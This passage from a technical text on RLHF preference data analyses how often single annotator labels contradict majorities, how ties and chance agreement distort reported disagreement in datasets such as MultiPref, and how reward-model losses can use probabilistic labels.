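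The true rate always falls between the two measurements. Comparing a label with an independent aggregate gives $m + q(1-2m)$, where $m$ is the true rate and $q$ is the probability that the aggregate matches the minority's choice. This measurement is too high because the aggregate is sometimes wrong about which choice is the majority's. Including the label in the aggregate gives a rate that is too low, because whichever side happens to have fewer votes is counted as the minority. A developer can report the two numbers as upper and lower bounds, which get closer together as the aggregate grows.

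The independent comparison is better for most purposes because it describes a real event, a new person contradicting an existing aggregate. But removing a label can leave a tie. With three labels, removing one leaves two, which tie whenever they disagree. With four, each label can be compared with the majority of the other three, which always have a winner if nobody may answer "tie".

In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked native Japanese listeners to compare two Japanese versions of an English utterance. Each listener had to pick an overall winner, and most comparisons had three listeners. On the test set, a randomly chosen listener agreed with the panel's majority 85.8% of the time. Huo and colleagues counted that listener's own vote when computing the majority. They acknowledge that this makes the figure mildly optimistic, but argue that leaving the vote out would be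 worse, because removing a majority voter from a 2–1 panel leaves a tie.

The panel results make it possible to do better. Of the 276 test comparisons with three listeners, 160 were unanimous and 116 split 2–1. In a split panel, two of the three possible pairs of listeners disagree, so the disagreement rate is two thirds of 116/276, or 28%. The bounds above then put the reversal rate against the true majority between 17% and 28%. Huo and colleagues also ran the test with Spanish versions, where more panels split:

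| Test comparisons with three listeners | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels | 58% | 47% |
| Two listeners disagree | 28% | 36% |
| One listener contradicts own panel's majority | 14% | 18% |
| One listener contradicts true majority | 17–28% | 23–36% |

In both languages, the rate with the listener's vote included is lower than the lowest reversal rate that fits the same votes. This always happens with panels of three, because that rate is exactly half the disagreement rate and the lower bound is higher than half. A Beta distribution with the observed disagreement gives a reversal rate of about 21% for Japanese. With 276 comparisons, allowing for sampling error widens the Japanese range to roughly 14–32%.

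To test whether three-person majorities are reliable, Huo and colleagues had all 20 listeners judge 30 of the comparisons, 14 of which are in the Japanese test set. At least 80% of the listeners chose the same version in ten of the 14, and a smaller majority did in the other four. Three listeners drawn at random from the 20 would pick the opposite winner 8.8% of the time if the full vote was 16–4, 14% if it was 15–5 and 42% if it was 11–9. A three-person majority is therefore fairly safe for each of the ten clear comparisons, where the risk is at most 8.8%, but less so for the other four, where it is between 14% and 42%. Huo and colleagues consider these comparisons too few to represent the whole test set.

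### Ties and agreement by chance

When annotators can answer "tie", a reversal rate needs a rule for what counts as a contradiction and what the total includes. In the sample record for the loan responses, two annotators chose A, one chose B and two marked a tie. Among those who named a winner, A leads 2–1. One can then describe the same five answers in three ways:

- 20% of the labels name the opposite winner.
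- 33% of the labels that name any winner name the opposite one.
- 60% of the labels differ from the aggregate, counting ties as different.

The 33% is the most relevant to a dataset that contains only decisive labels. The 60% is a poor estimate of how many winners are wrong, since two thirds of it comes from people who had no preference. A study that reports only "disagreement" could mean any of the three rates.

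Researchers often correct agreement for chance with a kappa statistic. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected from annotators who answer at random with the same overall frequencies, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

When the two options are equally common, $P_e$ is one half and kappa is $1 - 2D$, so a disagreement rate of 40% gives a kappa of 0.2. Kappa is then just the disagreement rate on another scale, and the reversal rate could still be anywhere from 28% to 40%.

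Kappa can also change when the two responses in a comparison are renamed, even if every annotator still prefers the same response. In MultiPref, labels for B outnumber labels for A by 1.78 to 1. This raises the chance agreement on decisive labels from 50% to 54%, so an observed agreement of 70% would give a kappa of 0.35 instead of 0.40. Randomly swapping A and B in half of the comparisons would bring kappa back to 0.40.

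The treatment of ties has a larger effect. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReFigBench*, asked people to compare PowerPoint slides that AI agents had built from scientific figures. The annotators could choose A, B or a tie, and about 30% of their 4,270 answers were ties. Independent annotators agreed 59.1% of the time on the 154 pairs that more than one of them judged. Fan and colleagues give no interval for this rate, but with 154 pairs, sampling error alone allows a range of about 51% to 67%.

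They also don't state whether a tie counts as an answer in this calculation. If it does, and the other answers divide evenly between A and B, chance agreement is 34% and kappa is 0.38. If they counted only annotator pairs with two decisive answers, chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.18, and 40.9% of those pairs named opposite winners. That share would be lower if ties count, because some of the disagreements would involve a tie.

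Fan and colleagues compare the 59.1% with the agreement rate of an automated judge, a language model that scored the slides. It agreed with 72.4% of the decisive human answers, which they present as evidence that it is reliable. But a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other even if its judgment is no better than theirs. If $p = 0.7$ for every pair, a judge that always names the majority's choice agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two people agree only 58% of the time. To assess a judge, one should compare it with how often a person agrees with an independent majority.

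### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each comparison in MultiPref, so the dataset can be used to compare groups of annotators. Its prompts come from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from collections of real chatbot conversations, and its responses come from six language models. The annotators rated the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness before giving an overall preference.

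*Whose Gold?*, a study from August 2026, treats the two experts and the two crowdworkers as separate pools and reduces each overall preference to A, B or a tie. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of comparisons, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within a group don't vary. That figure includes cases where one expert chose a winner and the other marked a tie, so the experts preferred opposite responses less often than that.

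Each pool had two annotators, so any disagreement within a pool left it without a majority. The main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6% of the total) in which both pools were unanimous. The pools reached different outcomes in 23.6% of these comparisons and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the sampling range for the 9.2% figure is about 8% to 10%.

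The study also reports what happens if the split pools stay in, under four rules for assigning them an outcome:

| Treatment of a pool whose two annotators differ | Comparisons | Pools have different outcomes | Pools name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Count the pool as a tie | 10,461 | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Count as B if either chose B, otherwise as a tie | 10,461 | 36.6% | 9.4% |
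| Count as A if either chose A, otherwise as a tie | 10,461 | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Count as A if either chose A, otherwise as B | 10,461 | 44.9% | 29.8% |

If a split pool counts as a tie, only unanimous pools can yield opposite winners, so the 9.2% and the 2.5% count the same cases. There are about 265 of them, which is 9.2% of 2,885 and 2.5% of 10,461.

The 29.8%, by contrast, comes mostly from the tie rule. Suppose one expert chooses A, while the other expert and both crowdworkers choose B. Under the last rule, the expert pool counts as choosing A, so the comparison counts as a disagreement between experts and crowdworkers, although three of the four people chose B. The 9.2% is more informative because it doesn't require assigning a majority to a tied pool.

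*Whose Gold?* describes the 9.2% as a lower bound, since comparisons on which both pools are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. That is plausible for conflicts between pairs of annotators, but the implications for experts and crowdworkers as groups are less clear, because two pairs drawn from the same population would also sometimes conflict. If a share $p$ of a population prefers one response, both pairs are unanimous with probability $(p^2+(1-p)^2)^2$, and unanimous for opposite winners with probability $2p^2(1-p)^2$. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across comparisons, two pairs from the same population would pick opposite winners in 14% of the comparisons where both are unanimous. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which has more lopsided comparisons, the rate would be 8%.

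This calculation leaves out ties. In 14.4% of the 2,885 comparisons, exactly one pool voted unanimously for a tie. Among comparisons where both pools named a winner, the conflict rate is therefore at least 10.7%, which is still between 8% and 14%. So the figure alone doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

The individual labels allow a direct test of whether experts and crowdworkers judge differently. When a comparison has two votes for A and two for B, there are six ways to choose which two votes came from the experts. In two of them, the experts agree with each other and oppose the crowdworkers. If expertise made no difference, one third of the 2–2 votes would therefore be conflicts between the two groups, and the 265 observed conflicts would require about 800 comparisons with a 2–2 vote. If MultiPref has far fewer, the groups do judge differently.

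The study found that the pools disagreed about as often when the models were similar in quality as when they were far apart. Their outcomes differed in 48.1% of comparisons in the most closely matched third and 51.4% in the third with the widest gap. But a large gap in average quality doesn't guarantee a large difference between any two responses, since a weak model can still answer a simple question well.

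*Whose Gold?* repeats the main analysis on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. MT-Bench's authors and a group of recruited experts had both judged 292 comparisons, and each group was internally unanimous on 246 of them. The two groups reached different outcomes on 30.5% of those 246. They named opposite winners on 8.5%, which is only 21 comparisons and has a sampling range of about 6% to 13%.

The similarity between this 8.5% and MultiPref's 9.2% may be a coincidence. Requiring unanimity removed only 16% of the comparisons here, against 72% in MultiPref, possibly because many comparisons here had only one annotator in one of the groups, which made that group unanimous automatically. If so, the 8.5% partly measures disagreement between individuals.

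A developer who uses a language model as the annotator also has to choose which human majority to test it against. In *Whose Gold?*, three models judged samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on the comparisons where a model gave consistent answers. The order of the responses mattered more than the choice of pool, since swapping the two responses reversed the models' verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. This means a single verdict from such a model is a noisy label, even without comparing it to human labels.

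### Average majority shares

Another common statistic is the average share of annotators who chose the majority's output. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports it for three datasets with several human labels per comparison. Subtracting this share from 100% gives the rate at which single labels disagree with the majority. Each label is counted in the majority vote it is compared with, so this rate understates the reversal rate, as the speech figures do.

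The average majority share also looks high even when people answer at random. If four annotators toss coins, they vote 4–0 one eighth of the time, 3–1 half of the time and 2–2 in the remaining three eighths, and the average majority share is

$$\tfrac18 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.75 + \tfrac38 \times 0.5 = 0.6875$$

For three annotators the same calculation gives 75%, and for five it gives 68.75% again. One therefore has to compare the reported values with what coin tosses would produce:

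| Dataset | Comparisons | Average labels per comparison | Average majority share | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 72–73% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | at most 75% |

The MultiPref value of 63% is lower than independent votes can produce on average, most likely because of ties. Halpern and colleagues say they excluded tie answers, but they list 0.25 as a possible majority share, which is impossible if only decisive votes count. That share could arise if one annotator chose A, three marked a tie, and all four stayed in the denominator. If so, the remaining 37% includes ties as well as labels that name the losing response.

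HelpSteer2's 74% is barely above the coin-toss level. Halpern and colleagues constructed these votes from separate helpfulness scores but don't explain what they did when an annotator gave both responses the same score, which happens often. This figure too may therefore depend more on the tie rule than on how much people disagree.

The 84% for Reddit TL;DR, where people compared two summaries of a post, is easier to interpret. A label differed from the majority of its own panel in about 16% of cases, so the reversal rate against the true majority should be somewhat higher. But the researchers kept only comparisons with at least two labels, a small part of the original data. If the original project chose unusual comparisons for repeated labeling, the rate may not apply to the rest.

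### Why model rankings can hide reversals

Despite the conflicts between experts and crowdworkers, *Whose Gold?* found that both pools ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. The two groups of MT-Bench annotators also agreed on the order of that benchmark's six models. This agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the conflicts are harmless.

A ranking depends on each model's win rate, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model takes part in 3,000 comparisons, and replacing experts with crowdworkers reverses the winner in 276 of them, or 9.2%. If 150 of the reversals favour the model and 126 go against it, its win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points. All 276 reversals still affect the training of a reward model, because it learns from each comparison separately.

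In MultiPref, changing the pool shifted the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. Two models swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. The study estimates the standard deviation of this difference at 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. If the difference is normally distributed, the two models 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance of swapping places.

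To estimate the risk for the whole ranking, *Whose Gold?* repeatedly resampled the comparisons and ranked the models by each pool. At least one model changed places between the two rankings in 28% of the samples. A separate calculation for evenly spaced models also gave 28%, which the paper treats as support for extending the calculation to larger rankings. With more models in the same range of win rates, the estimated chance of at least one change rises to 86% for ten models and 99.97% for twenty.

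These numbers are inconsistent. If one pair has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance that at least one pair swaps can't be 28%. The calculation gives 28% only because it replaces the real gaps with equal gaps of 4 points. With the real gaps, the same method gives about 60%, assuming the swaps are independent. The match with resampling is therefore weak support for the larger projections. Even without those projections, adding models within the same range makes swaps more likely, because the gaps become smaller and easier to reverse.

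An unchanged ranking is also weak evidence about the labels when it contains so few models. Six models form 15 pairs, and the study's 95% intervals for the agreement between rankings are wide enough to include one swapped pair for MultiPref and two for MT-Bench.

### Comparing a Bayesian label with the recorded winner

None of these four studies measures how often a Bayesian label from several people contradicts a single pairwise label. The 9.2% in MultiPref comes from comparing two pools, and the 59.1% in ReFigBench comes from comparing individuals. The speech and majority-share figures come from comparing a label with a simple majority that includes it.

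The Beta estimate with a symmetric prior always gives the same winner as the majority vote, so a reversal rate measured against the majority would be enough for it. Methods that can give a different winner, such as reliability weighting, need a separate measurement.

MultiPref's individual labels would allow this measurement. For each comparison, a developer can set aside one of the four labels at random and calculate the Bayesian label from the other three. Comparisons where those three favour neither response are left out. The reversal rate is the share of decisive held-out labels that disagree with the Bayesian label about the winner. If the method estimates annotators' reliability, it must do so without the held-out labels, because otherwise a tested label would still affect the aggregate through its annotator's weight.

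The Beta estimate also gives an expected reversal rate. With a uniform prior, a new label should contradict a 3–0 vote 20% of the time and a 2–1 vote 40% of the time. Both votes are equally common under that prior, so the overall rate should be 30%. If held-out labels contradict 3–0 votes much more often than 20%, the estimates are too confident. Reporting the rate separately for 3–0 and 2–1 votes also shows how many reversals go against strong evidence.

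If comparisons are independent, about 900 are enough to estimate a rate near 30% to within three percentage points. MultiPref has roughly two comparisons per prompt, and each annotator judged many comparisons, so the effective sample is smaller. Resampling whole prompts instead of single comparisons accounts for the dependence between comparisons that share a prompt. Resampling whole annotators shows how much the result depends on a few people.

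A developer who buys new labels for an existing dataset can use the recorded winner as the held-out label and count how often the aggregate of the new labels reverses it. This reversal rate describes the dataset only if the developer picks comparisons at random, because relabeling the most suspicious ones first would inflate it. If the new annotators come from a different population or follow different instructions, the rate combines the effect of that change with ordinary variation between annotators. The developer can separate the two by asking the new group for one extra label per comparison and leaving it out of the aggregate. If the extra label contradicts the aggregate 30% of the time and the recorded winner contradicts it 38% of the time, ordinary variation explains most of the reversals, and the remaining eight percentage points come from the change of people or instructions.

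## Telling annotator error from real differences of opinion

Suppose that in one population, 60% of people always prefer response A and 40% always prefer response B. In a second population, nobody has a fixed view, and each person chooses A with probability 0.6 every time they are asked. In both populations, a label from a randomly chosen person favours A with probability 0.6, and five randomly chosen annotators vote 3–2 for A about 35% of the time. If each person answers only once, we can't tell the two populations apart, however many annotators we ask.

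Asking the same people again can distinguish the settled population from the wavering one. Everyone in the settled population repeats their answer, so a single changed answer rules it out. In the wavering population, a person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, so all five annotators would repeat their answers only 4% of the time.

The difference matters because a chatbot that always gives response A disappoints the same 40% of the settled population every time. Tailoring the response to each user's taste could satisfy everyone. In the wavering population, no fixed group is disappointed every time, so tailoring would not help.

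### Asking the same people again

Most real populations lie between these extremes. Let $D$ be the rate at which two different people disagree, and $W$ the rate at which one person's two answers differ. If person $i$ chooses A with probability $p_i$, and answers independently each time, then $D - W$ is twice the variance of $p_i$ across people. The share of disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people is therefore

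$$1 - \frac{W}{D}$$

$D$ is 48% in both populations. The share is 100% in the settled population, where $W$ is zero, and zero in the wavering one, where $W$ is also 48%. If annotators changed 20% of their answers, the share would be 58%. The formula also works with averages over many comparisons, so each annotator needs to see only a few comparisons twice.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In its example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. That many repeats is enough to estimate how often annotators overall give the same answer twice, to within about four percentage points. For individual annotators, the paper suggests 15 to 20 repeats each, which gives only a rough figure, because someone who gives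 the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

Annotators who remember their answer to a comparison tend to repeat it when they see the comparison again, which makes their preferences look more stable than they are. Someone who always picks the response on the left will also look consistent if the display order stays the same, but will contradict themselves every time it changes. Swapping the responses in half of the repeats exposes this habit.

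Working conditions could also affect both of an annotator's answers in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material may change what annotators prefer. Independent changes in both directions would average out over many labels, but a lasting change in one direction would not. The paper presents no data to support this hypothesis, but it is still a reason to spread repeats over different days, because an annotator who prefers the short loan response when tired may choose it twice in the same shift.

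The second question can be a different comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys theoretical work on this problem. One comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but two per annotator can, under mild assumptions. For the loan responses, a developer could add a question about renting or buying a home, again with one response that recommends and one that weighs the options. If a taste for recommendations explains the 3–2 vote, the same people should choose the recommendation both times.

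Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Annotators can also repeat a bad answer because they overlooked the same factual error twice.

### How unstable ratings can be

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. Their own evidence comes from 100-point ratings in two datasets. PRISM participants rated how much they liked a chatbot's answers, and PluriHarms annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt.

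PRISM's researchers found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the cases the person had no real preference. In 14 others, they thought the person had made up a judgment on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

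These categories are the researchers' interpretation, and the 44 cases don't show how common inconsistency is because the researchers selected for it. They matched the prompt, response and model, but don't mention matching the earlier conversation, which might explain some of the differences.

In their most striking result, filtering out the more inconsistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators rated single prompts, with ratings above 50 counting as harmful, so the figure is not a reversal rate for pairwise winners.

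The researchers measured inconsistency by taking the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and dividing it by the variance expected for the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random. They didn't count changed answers. Suppose five prompts about hacking range from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a high variance, while one who gives all five a 90 has none. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between prompts can therefore be classed as inconsistent.

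The appendix reports the reversals as counts from a simulation with five annotators per prompt. Keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators reversed the result for 17 prompts compared with using all of them, and keeping only the less consistent half reversed it for 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, which would be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or 28 out of about 150. There is also no comparison with removing a random half of the annotators, which would reverse some close votes too.

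According to the abstract, filtering also shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. In the body of the paper, however, 13.19 points is the gap between the more and the less consistent annotators. If the two groups are equally large, removing one shifts the overall mean by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

The gap still matters, because the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful. A filter meant to remove noise would therefore also remove many of the more permissive annotators. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates a whole theme close to 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model.

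### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They found that in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference.

The researchers read 100 divided comparisons from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A comparison can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

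| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
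| Refusals | Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or faulty content | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. As with the loan responses, reasonable people could prefer either one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Its "errors" are faults in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, and no category covers careless annotation. If one response is much longer, a reader can attribute the disagreement to length even if the dissenting annotator wasn't paying attention. The researchers categorized only comparisons where annotators disagreed, so we don't know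 how often the same differences in length or format appear where annotators agreed. They also collected no new annotations, so they couldn't check whether dissenters would stand by their answers.

### How reward models score divided comparisons

In principle, a reward model can learn that people are split over a certain kind of response. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens by training Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, once on majority labels and once on every individual label. They then measured the average probability that each model gave to its own preferred response in new comparisons:

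| How annotators voted | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Mostly marked a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Divided | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on every label made them less confident in both cases. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less confident about comparisons that divided annotators, but still more confident than about ties.

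Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small difference in scores could identify divided comparisons. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divided comparison as more divided than a random one on which annotators agreed. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49. AUROC was better but still weak, at 0.58 to 0.65, for reward models that also predict how much people's opinions of a response vary.

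The small number of votes makes this test harder, because a few annotators can agree by chance on a contested comparison. But chance agreement doesn't explain why a model should be as confident about a split vote as about a unanimous one. A developer who has only a reward model's scores can't assume that a large gap between two scores means wide agreement among annotators.

### One score for a mixed population

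When people want different things, a model that gives each output a single score has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show how the Bradley-Terry model does this. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or their mood.

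Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a freely adjustable score for each output, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Under these conditions, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count, which is the average probability that an output wins against the others. The reason is that at the best fit, every output's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

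If we also count each output as tied with itself, which adds ½ to both sides, the left side becomes the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every output. An output with a higher average win rate therefore has a higher score.

This order can differ from the majority's preference. For example, there could be a third loan response, C, that goes through the considerations as B does but is clumsily written. Sixty percent of the annotators want a recommendation and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% want to decide for themselves and rank them B, C, A.

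| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted model gives B a 58% probability of beating A, although only 40% of people prefer B to A. Without C, which is a worse version of B, the model would rank A first.

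There is a case for choosing B, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that Borda count favours broadly acceptable outputs over divisive ones. If a developer replaces the votes with majority labels before fitting the scores, the scores instead rank outputs by how many others they beat, regardless of the size of each majority. A then comes first with two wins.

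Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would win.

When there are two responses and each gets its own independent score, Borda count and majority vote agree. They can differ when annotators rank several responses to one prompt. Real reward models also share parameters across all outputs, so they don't necessarily follow Borda count exactly. The survey describes cases where a model with a limited set of features ranks one response above another, even though every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

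### Is a minority vote an error?

The case for aggregation is that errors cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this for hidden context that adds a random amount to each output's value, independently and with the same distribution for every output. For most ordinary distributions, such as the normal, the fitted scores then rank outputs by their average value to people. Careless answers and passing moods might come close to meeting these conditions.

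Lasting differences in taste have linked effects on how people value the two responses. For example, people who want to decide for themselves value response B more and response A less. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model then involves deciding how to trade one group's wishes against another's, as well as estimation. The developer may make that decision without noticing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of how this can hurt a minority. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose including this information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the rest. Its average value is 3.2, but 80% of users prefer answers without it. Comparisons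 don't record how much a choice matters to people. The researchers prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank outputs by their average value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide. A defender of aggregation can also point out that a shared chatbot has to give some default answer, and that some minority votes are mistakes, such as votes for B from people who missed an error about the loan interest. In those cases, following the majority doesn't override a legitimate preference.

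Another defence is that better statistical models can handle the problem, for example by including terms for individual annotators and items. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different kinds of disagreement need different treatment. They would drop answers with no preference behind them, improve the question when answers depend on its wording, and use a method that represents several groups only for stable, considered differences. They also criticise personalising models without first checking that people have stable preferences.

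Both sides describe comparisons that really occur, so a single rule for a whole dataset will get some of them wrong. The 40% of votes for B come from a distinct minority in the settled population but not in the wavering one. A reliability model that assumes one correct winner would count that minority as inaccurate. Repeat questions can therefore settle part of the dispute, but the rest depends on why people give the answers they stick to.

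### Finding the cause of a split vote

Several causes can produce the same 3–2 vote, but they predict different results when a developer investigates further:

| Cause of the split | The same person asked again | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | Often changes their answer | Also fails easy comparisons |
| Near indifference | Often changes their answer | Passes easy comparisons and marks a tie if allowed |
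| Lasting taste | Repeats their answer | Makes similar choices in similar comparisons |
| Overlooked error | May repeat their answer | Changes it after seeing the correct fact |
| Different reading of the task | Repeats their answer | Agrees with others once the task is clear |

**Splitting votes by annotator pool** can show whether disagreement follows a known difference, such as expertise or country. As with the 2–2 votes in MultiPref, this requires checking more than one comparison to see whether votes split by pool more often than they would by chance. A developer who tries many groupings will find some apparent differences by luck, so they need to check any pattern on comparisons they didn't use to find it.

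A difference between annotator pools may still come from the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which could mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same question again won't reveal the problem. Interviewing a few annotators might reveal it, as might asking separate questions about accuracy, completeness and tone.

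Reading a sample of divided comparisons shows which causes of disagreement are common. Zhang and colleagues' categories are a useful starting point, but their three readers agreed only moderately when applying them independently (a kappa of about 0.6), so it helps to have at least two readers. They should also read some agreed comparisons, without knowing how people voted. If the responses differ in length just as often in the agreed comparisons, length is a weak explanation for the split votes.

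To look for **missing context**, the developer can start by checking the prompt. The loan question doesn't mention the interest rate, the user's savings or whether they want a recommendation, so annotators have to guess. The developer can write one version that asks for a clear recommendation and another that asks for help thinking through the decision, then show both to new annotators. If A wins easily with one version and B with the other, the original annotators disagreed mostly about what the user wanted.

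Developers can also lose context when they merge datasets. In Anthropic's preference data, annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds without indicating which criterion applied to each comparison. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot, the model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels.

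They also trained models that predict a range of values for each response, and calculated the share of the variation in value that the responses explained. With one version of the method, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A drop like this after merging two datasets suggests that the developer should record which instructions each annotator followed.

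When a prompt leaves out something important, the best response may be to ask the user a question, but automated evaluation can penalize this. Zhang and colleagues had a language model score responses to ambiguous prompts out of 10. Responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A developer who adds a clarifying question as a third loan response should therefore have people judge it as well as a language model.

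## Training on probabilistic labels

Repeating questions and adding annotators may show why the loan comparison ended 3–2, but the developer still has to turn the votes into a training target. The usual losses for reward models and DPO take one winner per comparison, though a small change lets them take a probability instead.

### The loss for a probabilistic label

Let $q$ be the estimated probability that people prefer A, and let $d$ be A's lead, the difference between the two scores. The cross-entropy loss weights the loss for each possible winner by its probability:

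$$L(d) = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

With $q = 1$ this is the familiar loss for a hard label. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - q$, so training raises A's lead while the model's prediction is below $q$ and lowers it when the prediction is above $q$. The loss is lowest where the two are equal, at

$$d^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With c = 1, the Beta estimates for votes of 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 for A give optimal leads of 0.29, 0.92 and 1.79. A hard label has no finite optimal lead, so training on it would keep pushing the scores apart even if two of the five annotators preferred B.

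The same loss works in DPO, where $d$ is the difference between the policy's implicit scores, and Cho and colleagues call this version VDPO. A chatbot that matches $q$ won't necessarily give response A with probability $q$, because $d$ multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{d/\beta}$, relative to the reference model. With a target of 0.6 and β = 0.1, the value Cho and colleagues used, that factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model gives both loan responses equally often, the trained model would give A about 98% of the time. It would produce a 60–40 mix only with β = 1.

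### Five votes as five examples

A developer can also enter each vote as a separate comparison with a hard label. For a 3–2 vote, the five losses add up to

$$-3\log\sigma(d) - 2\log\sigma(-d) = 5\,\big[-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

When five votes split three to two, their summed loss is five times the loss for a probabilistic label of 0.6, so both losses are lowest when the majority's response leads by 0.41 in reward. Ordinary training on all the votes is therefore already training on vote shares. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual label and found them less confident than models trained on majority labels, which is consistent with this.

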